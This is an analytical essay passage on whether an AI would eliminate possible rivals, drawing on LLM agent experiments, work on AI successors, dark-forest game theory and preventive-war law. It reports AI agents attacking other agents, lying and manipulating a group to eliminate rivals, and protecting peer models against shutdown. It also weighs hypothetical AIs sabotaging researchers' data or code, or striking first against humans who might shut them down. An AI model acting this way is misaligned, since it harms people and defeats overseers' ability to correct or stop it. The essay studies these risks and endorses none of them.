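An experiment on scarcity is closer to the resource route. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put two agents next to each other in a simulated world without food. Each agent had 20 units of energy, lost at least one per step and died when it ran out. The researchers didn't give the agents a goal of surviving, but told them they could share energy, or attack and kill another agent to take its energy.

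GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate dropped to 16.7 percent.

Masumori and Ikegami's experiment is too small to support their view that it shows evidence of genuine survival instincts. All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. The instructions also presented killing as one of a few available moves, and a single sentence about a game removed most of GPT-4o's attacks. The agents that did attack were trying to get energy. The test didn't give them a harmless neighbour that might become dangerous later, which is the case that matters for whether an AI would try to remove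 every possible rival.

Studies of competition give mixed evidence. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a review, reports that language models in repeated games rarely betray a partner first but usually retaliate. An agent that waits to be attacked isn't following the elimination form. But the same review describes agents that lied about their identity and manipulated a group to eliminate rivals. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found that competitive pressure made debating agents hostile to one another, and that a fair judge who gave feedback on the task reduced the hostility considerably. The agents' surroundings therefore seem to matter as well as their goals.

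Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, gave 13 models 400 simulated test cases, 100 of which concerned attempts to undermine other agents for advantage. A risk score built from 29 simpler tasks correlated at 0.84 with each model's failure rate across all 400 cases. Capability alone didn't explain the differences, since GPT-5.2 failed less often than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro. But the researchers built each case around a harmful objective, so the results show which models are more likely to carry one out, not how often a model with an ordinary task would act against its competitors.

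*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, provides the most direct evidence against a general drive to remove rivals. All the models evaluated, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model without being given that goal. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers considered two explanations. The models may have been copying patterns of human loyalty from their training data, or they may have a general aversion to harming other agents. A general aversion would protect humans too, but loyalty to other AIs would not, and that loyalty could make a model less willing to help people shut another AI down.

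## Which possible rivals would the rule spare?

An AI that removed humans because they might build a rival would still have to worry about the systems it might build itself. Humans face a similar problem, because their descendants could become powerful and turn against them. Applied consistently, the rival argument might give an AI a reason not to improve itself and people a reason not to have children. The argument would then prove too much, unless there is a good reason to fear some possible rivals and not others.

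### An AI's own successors

Many accounts of AI risk assume that a capable AI would improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) argues that most AIs able to do this would have good reason not to. When he says that AIs "fear" something, he means only that they act as if they did.

Salib starts from three premises that people use to argue that AI threatens humans. An AI can combine any level of ability with any goal, most goals give it reasons to seek resources and protect itself, and it is hard to give an AI the goals one intends (the alignment problem). None of these premises depends on who builds the AI. Salib imagines a paperclip machine that builds a more powerful system to collect steel. The new system starts dismantling the paperclip machine's hardware and destroys the machine when it tries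 to disable the new system.

Under unlimited precaution, no AI could build a more capable system, because it is always conceivable that the new system would turn on it. An AI that weighed probabilities might still take the risk. Suppose an AI expects to make half of all the paperclips it could make, a loyal successor would make 95 percent of them, and a disloyal one would make none. The AI should build the successor if the chance of disloyalty is 40 percent, but not if it is 60 percent. If its developers are about to shut it down, so that it expects to make only 5 percent without a successor, it should build one even if the chance of disloyalty is 90 percent. Salib's argument is therefore weakest for an AI that expects to achieve little without a successor.

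One objection is that an AI that improves itself doesn't create a rival, because the improved system is the same agent. Salib replies that being the same agent doesn't matter, because the AI has to decide by its present goals and would oppose a change that replaced them, whether the result was a new machine or its own altered code.

Giving both versions the same training target doesn't guarantee that they have the same goals. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests that each needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so the AI learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, training that rewards paperclips might leave one machine caring about bending metal and its successor caring about casting it. The first machine would regard its successor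 as a failure, even though the successor would make more paperclips.

Exact copies would have the same goals but might still be rivals. If a machine's goal is to maximize the metal that it bends itself, its copy will have the same goal for itself, and the two will compete for metal. Salib expects such self-centred goals to be common, because developers usually reward a system for what it does and not for what happens elsewhere.

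The objection works better for modest improvements. Salib accepts that faster hardware would carry relatively little risk, though he thinks a large enough speedup might change an AI's priorities. An AI could also become much more capable by gathering more data, using better tools or running copies that it deletes after each task. None of these methods puts a new mind in charge, so his argument applies mainly to retraining and new systems.

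### If the AI learns to pass on its goals

An AI that had solved the alignment problem could improve itself safely. Salib therefore asks in what order an AI would acquire three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
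| Improve, recognise, align | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align the result | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without pausing | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can do all three | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do all three | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

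Salib considers the third order by far the most likely, because he expects AIs to acquire the easier abilities first. To recognise the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself, it must also be able to do advanced machine learning research. Alignment is probably harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system with the wrong goals than with the right ones. He predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if they have any influence over it.

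If alignment turned out to be easier than improvement, AIs could improve themselves without hesitation. But Salib argues that humans, who can already improve AI, would then probably solve alignment soon too. This is reassuring only if humans solve it first. He admits that if people built a superhuman AI directly, it would probably solve alignment before they did, and could then build even more capable systems that shared its goals rather than human ones.

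### If developers improve it anyway

The third objection is the most serious, because developers can train a better model even if the current one would prefer that they didn't. When Salib was writing, GPT-4 could explain the dangers of advanced AI but did not seem very good at machine learning research. Humans were making the improvements, and leading American companies kept going despite calls for a pause. One of their main arguments was that competitors in China would continue even if they stopped.

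Salib thinks AIs might find it easier than humans to hold back collectively. The first AI able to improve itself would have no others to persuade, and a handful could agree more easily than the several dozen laboratories he thought capable of breakthroughs. But he accepts that humans would probably keep building capable AIs, and that cooperation among AIs could break down as their number grew.

Even if Salib is right about what a goal-directed AI would prefer, that preference matters less as long as humans decide whether to build the next system. The closest evidence for such a preference comes from Migliarini and colleagues, who found that many models change their advice when they are the ones to be replaced.

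Salib suggests that AIs might resist by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. They would have an extra motive, because developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. If he is right, an AI that avoided building successors would also have a reason to stop humans from building them. Its caution would therefore do nothing to protect humans, and might make conflict with them more likely.

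### Fear of descendants

The economist Robin Hanson argues that the fear of AI is really a fear of descendants who differ from us. He made an early version of this argument in a reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, which a later forum post reprints as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. Muehlhauser and Salamon had warned that machines might surpass humans at almost everything and destroy what humans value. Hanson quoted the warning but replaced "machines" with "descendants", and argued that the worry didn't depend on whether the descendants were machines.

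Hanson's explanation is that humanity's power has grown at an increasing rate, and that values change faster when power grows faster. People therefore share more of their lives with younger, stronger generations who disagree with them. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted much firmer control, and wanted to slow progress until someone could build machines with stable, desirable goals. Hanson calls people who want this "value totalitarians", because either every team building AI would have to accept approved values or the first team to succeed would have to stop all the others. He is wary of the power this would require, though he concedes that it deserves consideration.

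Hanson (2025) repeated the charge in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, after Yudkowsky and Soares published their 2025 book on superintelligence. In his summary, they argue that nobody can predict what a mind will want long after training or evolution has shaped it, and that most of what a powerful AI could want would lead it to kill us. He replies that the same reasoning applies to any descendants. He divides future people into a small group like us and a large group that has changed. If unpredictable values and greater power are enough to make the large group deadly, he argues, we must prevent it from existing, even if everyone in it is human.

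Hanson also doubts that training reveals nothing about an AI's later goals, or that people can influence an AI only early on. They might be able to observe its behaviour and reward or correct it over a long period. To the objection that AI would change faster than humans, he replies that human culture changes quickly too.

The comparison with descendants is still too loose to settle much. The person who reposted Hanson's 2012 comment points out that calling a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child would not be a reason to treat it like one. Human generations also have similar bodies, long childhoods and a need for one another's help. Those similarities don't guarantee good behaviour, but they give parents much better evidence about a baby than engineers have about a new kind of mind.

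But Hanson's charge is fair when applied to unlimited precaution. Parents can't rule out that a grandchild will become a tyrant, and preventing every such possibility would require control over all births and education. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Lantz paraphrases Hanson as saying that our ancestors took the same risk by allowing us to exist. Hanson worries that people who fear where change might lead will coordinate globally to prevent it, keep humanity in the solar system for ever and let civilization slowly decay.

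### What Carlsmith grants

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a related accusation from Hanson, who says that people who fear AI are "othering" it, by which he means treating a group as dangerous because it seems different. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Both beliefs are false, on this argument, so the extra fear is just favouritism towards one's own group.

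Carlsmith mainly criticises the second step. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson argues that companies will design AIs to think and act roughly like humans to fit human jobs, and that law and competition will restrain them. Carlsmith replies that an AI could do a human job without having human values. He also doubts that laws would protect humans once AIs held most of the physical power. He adds that some differences, such as a neighbour's willingness to murder babies, are good reasons for fear. People like Yudkowsky don't care that AIs are made of silicon and are generally willing to consider their welfare, so the fear isn't simply prejudice against machines.

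Carlsmith takes Hanson's point about future humans more seriously. Suppose that even without AI, human values would eventually change so much that we would still find the resulting world worthless after careful reflection. Anyone who cares about the long-term future would then have a reason to control the values of future people too. Carlsmith finds this uncomfortable, and thinks people who want to align AI should as well.

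Hanson asks, aren't we glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them? Carlsmith answers that this is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. If we created beings who wanted to maximize suffering, they would be glad we hadn't interfered. He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks, after reflection, would approve of how values changed. Aristotle defended slavery, but good arguments might have changed his mind. Hanson can't easily rely on this answer, because he thinks reasoning had little to do with how values changed.

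Carlsmith also denies that influencing which people come to exist is brainwashing. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create a woman who only wants paperclips, diverting it to a button that creates someone else does nothing to her mind. But he adds that this example fits AI training less well, because developers keep changing a system that already exists.

Hanson's two kinds of fear call for different precautions. A parent can insist that her son not kill her without insisting that he share her religion. Likewise, a government could require evidence that an AI won't attack people and still not try to set the values of every later generation. His warning about oppressive control is a much stronger objection to setting values than to requiring such evidence.

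### Four ways to draw the line

Anyone who follows the elimination form without exceptions must give up successors, children and allies, since any of them could conceivably become an enemy. A paperclip machine that refused all help would make fewer paperclips, and a farmer who wanted to keep her land in the family could have no heirs. The rule would defeat the aims it was supposed to protect. To avoid this, its followers need a principle for deciding which possible rivals count.

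One obvious option is to spare rivals who share one's values, which would include a loyal successor and most children. But shared values are hard to verify, as the AI that collected useless keys shows, and they don't always prevent conflict, since two brothers can both want the throne. The rule would also still condemn many harmless neighbours, because people with different values can live together peacefully. An AI that cared only about paperclips would spare hardly any humans on this basis.

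A rule that required evidence of intent would spare the harmless neighbour, the child and the ally until one of them showed signs of planning an attack. But a capable enemy can hide its plans, and a successor may not form any until after its creator has built it. Hanson's answer in Quillette is to test AIs in unusual situations, especially for deception, as employers and governments already do with people. Such tests would help, but a system that recognised a test could behave well until it was over.

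If capability were the only criterion, the rule would spare weak rivals even if they were hostile and condemn strong ones even if they were friendly, starting with the best successors and allies. Capability is more useful as one condition among several, because someone who can't do serious harm isn't much of a threat. Even then, anyone following the rule would have to allow for growth, since children become adults and companies buy more computers.

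Binding agreements have the advantage that the two sides don't need to share values or read each other's minds. Hanson points out that working adults could kill all the retirees and take their property. He thinks they refrain less out of kindness than because they fear punishment and because a first seizure would make it easier for someone else to seize their own property next. But punishment deters only those whom others are strong enough to punish, so Carlsmith doubts that it would restrain AIs with most of the power. Few people would also accept a principle that left babies unprotected because they can't make agreements. Salib suggests that AIs could reveal their plans by showing each other their code, which might make it easier for them to bind themselves to one another than to humans.

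That would not necessarily unite AIs against humans. A reader of Carlsmith observes that clever people could combine to defeat everyone else but don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as one group. Another reader replies that humans might be no better off if AIs stayed divided, unless many of them were reliably on humans' side.

None of these principles is enough alone, but they can work together. Capability and evidence of intent help show who poses a threat, while shared values and enforceable agreements make a threat less likely. An AI that judged humans this way would have no reason to remove a farmer who had never written code. It might still count the engineers at an AI company as rivals, because they have the skill to build another superintelligence and evidently intend to.

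## What happens when both sides reason this way?

Engineers who learned that an AI saw them as rivals would have a good reason to shut it down, and an AI that foresaw this would have one more reason to act first. Because each side's precautions threaten the other, the two can end up at war even if neither wants anything the other has.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes listed three causes of quarrel: competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory. Distrust can lead people who only want to keep what they have to attack, because they can't be sure that their neighbours want no more than that. Jean-Jacques Rousseau made the same point about states when he wrote that many wars are "unjust precautions for the protection of the assailant's own possessions" (quoted in Baliga and Sjöström, 2004, *Arms Races and Negotiations*).

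The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example from 1960, a homeowner goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar has reason to fire first if he thinks the homeowner is about to shoot, or even if he thinks the homeowner expects him to shoot.

### One chance in seven

A small game shows how much fear it takes for a state to strike. Two states each choose whether to wait or strike without knowing the other's choice. The numbers measure how good each result is for the state that is choosing.

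| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | −10 |
| Strike | 2 | −4 |

Peace is the best result for both sides, so neither would gain from conquest. If r is the chance that the other side strikes, waiting is worth 3 − 13r on average and striking is worth 2 − 6r. Striking is better once r exceeds 1/7, or about 14 percent.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one where both states wait and one where both strike, because a state that expects peace should wait and a state that expects an attack should strike. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by striking no matter what the other does, so even complete trust would not prevent a war.

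Now suppose each state's leader comes from a pool of 100 people, and both sides know the pool's makeup. Five are aggressors who always strike. Ten are nervous, perhaps because their capitals are close to the border, and would lose 28 instead of 10 if they waited while the other side struck. For them, striking is better once r exceeds 4 percent. The other 85 are ordinary leaders with the payoffs in the table.

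An ordinary leader first considers the 5 percent chance that her rival is an aggressor, which is well below her limit. But a nervous rival makes the same calculation about her, and 5 percent is enough to make him strike. Her chance of being attacked is therefore at least 15 percent, so she and every other ordinary leader strike too. War is now certain, and in about 90 percent of cases neither leader is an aggressor. With seven nervous leaders instead of ten, the chance of attack would be 12 percent, and the ordinary leaders could wait.

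### How an arms race becomes certain

Baliga and Sjöström prove a general version of this result. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get zero. A government that doesn't build loses d if the other does. A government that builds loses c, an amount only it knows, and gains a small amount μ (mu) if the other hasn't built. The loss c can be financial, political or moral, but it is always less than d, so a government that is sure the other will build also builds. Governments whose c is below μ build whatever the other does.

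Whether fear spreads from these few governments to the rest depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition:

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c,

where F(c) is the probability that a government's cost is c or less. A government with cost c that expects every government with a lower cost to build then faces an expected loss at least as large as the cost of building. If the condition holds, the only equilibrium is one in which both governments always build, however small μ is, as long as it is above zero.

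For example, suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, that d is 10 and that μ is 0.08. Only 1 percent of governments are sure to build. That 1 percent makes building worthwhile for any government with a cost below about 0.18, which raises the share to 2.2 percent. The next two steps raise it to 3.8 and 5.7 percent, and the share reaches 100 percent by the fourteenth step.

The spread stops if governments with low costs are rare enough, or if each side knows the other's cost fairly precisely. The spread also depends on mutual fear. If both sides know one government's true cost, peace is possible again, and likely when few governments are sure to build. A state can therefore reduce the danger by making its own motives easy to check, even if its rival stays secretive.

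Talking can help too, which is surprising because every government wants its rival to disarm and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which what a government says depends on its cost of arming. Governments with the highest costs, the large majority, truthfully say they are doves. Those with the lowest costs also say they are doves but build weapons anyway, and those in between say they are hawks. If both governments say they are hawks, neither builds. If both say they are doves, only those that lied build, and if one says hawk and the other dove, both build.

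The hawks accept more arms races in return for always knowing what the other side will do. By identifying themselves, they also stop fear from spreading, because it spreads through the people in the middle. If the ten nervous leaders in the earlier example could be identified, an ordinary leader facing one of the other 90 would have only a 5.6 percent chance of facing an aggressor, so she could wait. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the probability of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero if the governments that are sure to build are rare enough.

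Talking helps only if both sides pay attention, and there is always another equilibrium in which each ignores what the other says. It also fails if striking first brings a large advantage, because a side might then attack even a rival it knew to be peaceful. Talk can't fix a faulty warning system either. And a government that trusts a rival that seems peaceful will sometimes be wrong. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of the British one, and later broke the agreement. In 1912 Winston Churchill had proposed that Britain and Germany pause building warships, but Germany took a hard line and the race went on.

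### The dark forest

In *The Dark Forest* (2008), the novelist Liu Cixin imagined a universe in which neither talk nor inspection could help. He compares it to a forest full of armed hunters, each of whom hides and shoots any other he finds. A character derives this from two axioms: survival is a civilization's primary need, and civilizations keep expanding while the total matter in the universe stays the same. The novel applies the elimination form to whole civilizations and presents it as self-interest.

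Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, supports this idea with a simple game. A civilization that discovers Earth gains something by destroying it and risks destruction if it does nothing. Striking is the best move because the game assumes that the attacker loses nothing by striking, the attack always works, no third civilization notices it, and Earth would also gain by attacking. Naudé then recommends speeding up AI development as a precaution against alien AI. Someone worried about AI made on Earth could use the same kind of reasoning to recommend slowing development down.

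The two axioms lead to the dark forest only with further conditions. *Dark Forest Theory*, a formal reconstruction with computer-checked proofs, adds five and shows how peace could survive if any one of them is dropped.

| Added condition | What could keep the peace without it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can enforce agreements | A treaty that punishes attackers |
| Nobody can verify another's intentions | Proof that a civilization is peaceful |
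| Messages take a very long time | Frequent dealings, in which each side can answer a betrayal |
| A weak civilization may suddenly become powerful | Time to watch a neighbour before deciding |
| A first strike can improve the attacker's chances of survival | Defences that make most attacks fail |

Even with all five, striking is not always the better choice. Suppose a strike succeeds with probability q, and a failed strike reveals the attacker and leads the target to strike back. If the other downsides of striking are negligible compared with extinction, striking first is better only when the chance that the other side will strike exceeds 1 − q. This threshold is 10 percent if nine strikes in ten succeed, but 70 percent if only three in ten do. Fearing extinction more does not lower the threshold further, because a civilization risks extinction by attacking as well as by waiting.

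The novel also relies on a "chain of suspicion", in which each side's fear increases the other's until both are sure to attack. According to *Dark Forest Theory*, this happens only if the original threat is already above the limit for striking, or if civilizations differ enough for fear to spread from the most nervous to the rest, as it did among the 100 leaders. The case for hiding is much stronger because it requires only that some civilizations are hostile, that broadcasting makes discovery more likely, and that extinction is bad enough to outweigh the benefits of contact.

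Simulations on the same site suggest that the outcome depends heavily on whether attacks take few resources and go unseen. In one, a tenth of civilizations were hostile and 70 percent of strikes succeeded, but each strike could expose the attacker to others. Striking nearly died out among the civilizations that weren't hostile. It lasted when hostile civilizations were common, almost every strike worked and outsiders never saw one. In another simulation, civilizations grew and sometimes jumped ahead suddenly. Those that weren't hostile attacked 68 percent of the much smaller civilizations they found, but only 1 percent of their equals. They attacked smaller neighbours even when no civilization was hostile, as long as an attack took very few resources. These results illustrate the model and are not evidence about real aliens, but they suggest that a large gap in strength can be more dangerous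 than fear between equals.

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, objects that space isn't dark, because advanced civilizations could look for others with very large telescopes or probes without waiting for a radio message. If they destroyed whatever they found, they would probably have found Earth by now. He also argues that if fear made everyone hide, nobody would be left to do the exterminating. This second objection is weaker, because a hidden civilization could still attack, though doing so might reveal its position. Noah Smith accepts that it could make sense to hide from a murderous civilization, but denies that this makes it rational to become one. The formal reconstruction supports him except where strikes demand little of the attacker and usually succeed.

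An AI and its developers would be in a better position than Liu's hunters, because they can exchange messages in moments and live in a world with courts and police. But developers can't reliably verify an AI's goals, and its abilities might grow suddenly.

### Rights that make peace pay

Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would use those courts to prevent a war between humans and AIs. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers an AI that has somewhat different goals from humans, can plan strategically, and could win or lose a fight with them. Under present law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will, so each side has a reason to attack first.

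In the model, humans and the AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. Attacking means trying to permanently remove the other side's power, which for humans includes shutting the AI down.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance alone can't solve it. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help either, because it already expects humans to switch it off. Giving it a right not to be deleted might help, but humans would have to give something up to grant that right, and they could revoke it later. The right also works only for certain payoffs. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, they would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience better for the AI than fighting. They would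 then end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. For example, an AI could agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal. A court could not enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because no courts would remain after the promise was broken. But if each small deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are together worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

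The proposal turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, so a side that expects an attack should still attack. The peace is safer when the two sides expect more trade. If they expect 1,667 deals, attacking at the start is better once the chance that the other side will attack exceeds about one in 1,000. If they expect 2,000 deals, that chance has to exceed one in two. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

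Impatience is a bigger problem than they allow. They leave it out of the model and say that including it would generally just require more deals. But if each deal is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000, so no number of deals can make up for the 5,000. Peace then requires larger or more frequent deals.

Humans would also need something to sell. An AI that was better than people at everything might still pay them to look after its servers if its own time was worth more elsewhere. It would stop paying them if it ran short of something people need to stay alive, such as energy, and their work was worth less to it than the amount they used. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could win with almost no losses and had no use for human work.

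The most worrying possibility is that trade makes an AI rich enough to become that powerful. To prevent this, they would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, and would deny them rights to privacy and to copy themselves. They also argue that rights can't make a war more likely, because without rights a war is practically certain. This follows from the payoffs they assume, but they admit that humans and AIs might be in a stag hunt from the start. In that case peace would be possible without rights, and giving the AI wealth could make a later war harder for humans to win.

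A more general reason to expect a deal is that war destroys resources. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 percent from fighting, so both should prefer an even split. Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, point out that this reasoning holds only under certain assumptions, including complete information. Humans and AIs probably wouldn't have complete information, because they would know too little about each other's strength and aims.

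### Threats against data centres

States may fear each other's AI projects in the same way. A government could worry that a rival will use a superintelligence to dominate it, or will lose control of one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose turning this fear into a deterrent. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

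Under this arrangement, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start by spying on it and covertly corrupting its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its power supply, and bomb its data centres as a last resort. Because every leading state is vulnerable, none should expect to win by racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these threats clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger war.

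Sabotage of this kind would kill far fewer people than a nuclear exchange, which makes the threat easier to believe. But nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack that everyone can see. A government considering sabotage has to judge whether a rival's project is about to become dangerous, and a dangerous training run may look much like a harmless one.

Suppose a government considers domination by a rival as bad as a major war, and sabotaging the rival's project has a 50 percent chance of stopping it and a 5 percent chance of starting a war. Sabotage is then worth attempting if the project has more than a 10 percent chance of leading to domination. The rival can't see the government's estimate of that chance, so it doesn't know how far it can safely go. If the rival keeps backup copies and hidden data centres, the chance of stopping the project might fall to 10 percent, and sabotage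 would be worthwhile only if domination was more likely than not. Each state therefore has a reason to hide and protect its projects, which makes the others more suspicious and the threat of sabotage less effective.

The policy could also bring back the fear of surprise attack. A state that expects sabotage might try to disable its rival's hackers or missiles first. Inspection would reduce the danger, since in Baliga and Sjöström's model fear spreads less easily when even one side's motives are known. But a government that expects sabotage will be reluctant to show inspectors where its important machines are.

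## When may a state strike at a threat that does not yet exist?

If a government bombs a rival's data centre because of what the machines there might one day do, it is attacking a threat that does not yet exist. Lawyers and philosophers call this preventive action, as distinct from preemptive action, which is a strike against an attack that is about to happen. The elimination form of unlimited precaution requires preventive action against every conceivable enemy, but most lawyers accept no more than preemptive action.

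### A steamboat on the Niagara

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada occupied an island in the Niagara River, and an American steamboat, the *Caroline*, brought them men and supplies. A British force crossed to the New York shore at night, killed at least one American, set the boat on fire and let it drift towards the falls. *The case of Alexander McLeod* recounts that the American minister in London demanded redress in May 1838 and called the raid a breach of American sovereignty. Britain replied that it had acted in self-defence.

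In 1841 the US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, answered that self-defence could excuse such a raid only if the need for it was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force used also had to be limited to what that need required. Lord Ashburton, who negotiated for Britain, accepted this standard the next year but insisted that the raid had met it. The rebels were already fighting, so the British were acting on more than a forecast. Lawyers nevertheless turned Webster's formula into the usual test for striking first. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) divides the test into three requirements: the attack must be imminent, force must be necessary, and the force must be no greater than is needed to counter the attack.

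The UN Charter of 1945 bans force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself. *Article 51* preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which, read literally, means a state must wait until it is attacked. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, whose analysis Middle East Eye reported, describes two looser readings. One allows force against an imminent attack, and the other allows it against threats that may come later. He says most international lawyers consider the second untenable.

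Much therefore depends on what "imminent" means. D'Alessandra distinguishes a temporal sense, in which the attack is on its way, from a contextual one, in which the defender has a "last window of opportunity" to stop it. A fleet steaming towards a port is imminent in the temporal sense. The contextual sense might cover a reactor that is about to start running, because bombing it once it is running would scatter radioactive material.

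Israel faced that deadline when it bombed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, in 1981. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. According to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), the United States joined the vote because it saw no evidence that Iraq was planning an attack, and held that a state's capacity to destroy another is not enough to justify using force against it.

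### The case for striking early

Webster wrote when armies took weeks to assemble and their neighbours could watch. A state targeted by a nuclear missile has only minutes to respond. If it waits until an enemy is fuelling the missile, it may have no defence left, and once the enemy has a working weapon, attacking it risks nuclear retaliation. The only safe time to act may then be years before any attack, when nobody can prove that one is coming.

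Early action can also prevent much more harm than it causes. In 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert. Seven years later the Islamic State captured the surrounding region. Suppose a strike of this kind would kill 500 people, and leaving the reactor alone would mean a 5 percent chance of a nuclear attack that kills 200,000. Waiting would then lead to 10,000 deaths on average, so the strike would save a net 9,500 lives on average if it removed the danger and created no new one.

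In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer allows a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. He thought Israel met these conditions in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. But he rejects attacks on a neighbour that is merely growing stronger, because its people have not yet done anything to lose their right to be left alone, and the attacker would be killing them for something their government might do later.

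The evidence also gets weaker the further ahead a government looks. Suppose it estimates a 70 percent chance that a rival will build a bomb, a 20 percent chance that the rival would then want to use it, and a 20 percent chance that deterrence would then fail. The chance of an attack is only 2.8 percent, though each step sounded worrying. The government must also guess who will rule the rival state by then.

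In his 2004 article *Preventive War*, the philosopher David Luban objects to a general rule permitting preventive war, because the permission would extend to every state and most states have a rival that could become dangerous. India and Pakistan, for example, could each cite the other's arsenal. Each would also know that the other was permitted to strike, which would add to the mutual fear that can lead two peaceful states into war.

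Luban makes an exception for what he calls rogue states, which combine a militaristic ideology and a record of violence with a build-up of arms. This seems a reasonable compromise, because all three are visible before such a state attacks. Its weakness is that the government that wants to strike first usually decides whether its enemy fits the description.

### Iraq and the one percent doctrine

The Bush administration's National Security Strategy of September 2002 called for action against emerging threats "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The administration called this preemption, but an attack with no known time or place is not imminent in Webster's sense. The strategy also warned other nations not to use preemption as a pretext for aggression, so the administration had seen the problem with letting every state act this way.

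The one percent doctrine was more extreme. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind traces it to November 2001, when officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. He reports that Vice President Cheney applied it to the chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon.

Treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty multiplies the expected harm by 100. Suppose a terrorist attack has a 1 percent chance of happening and would kill 100,000 people, and a war to prevent it would kill 50,000.

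| | One such threat | 100 such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths if the government waits | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths the doctrine assumes if it waits | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Deaths if it goes to war | 50,000 | 5 million |

A government that follows the doctrine believes that each war saves a net 50,000 lives, but on average each war kills 49,000 more people than it saves. After 100 wars, the government has killed 5 million people and stopped an average of one attack. It also can't tell which threats to deal with first, because the doctrine treats a 1 percent chance and a 90 percent chance as equally certain. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the war would provoke such an attack, the doctrine doesn't favour war, because it must treat that attack as certain too.

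The doctrine is much more sensible when the response takes little effort and does little harm. With 1,000 expected deaths at stake, the government should certainly question the scientists and press Pakistan to watch them. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, flew to Islamabad to do that, and the trip was justified without inflating the probability.

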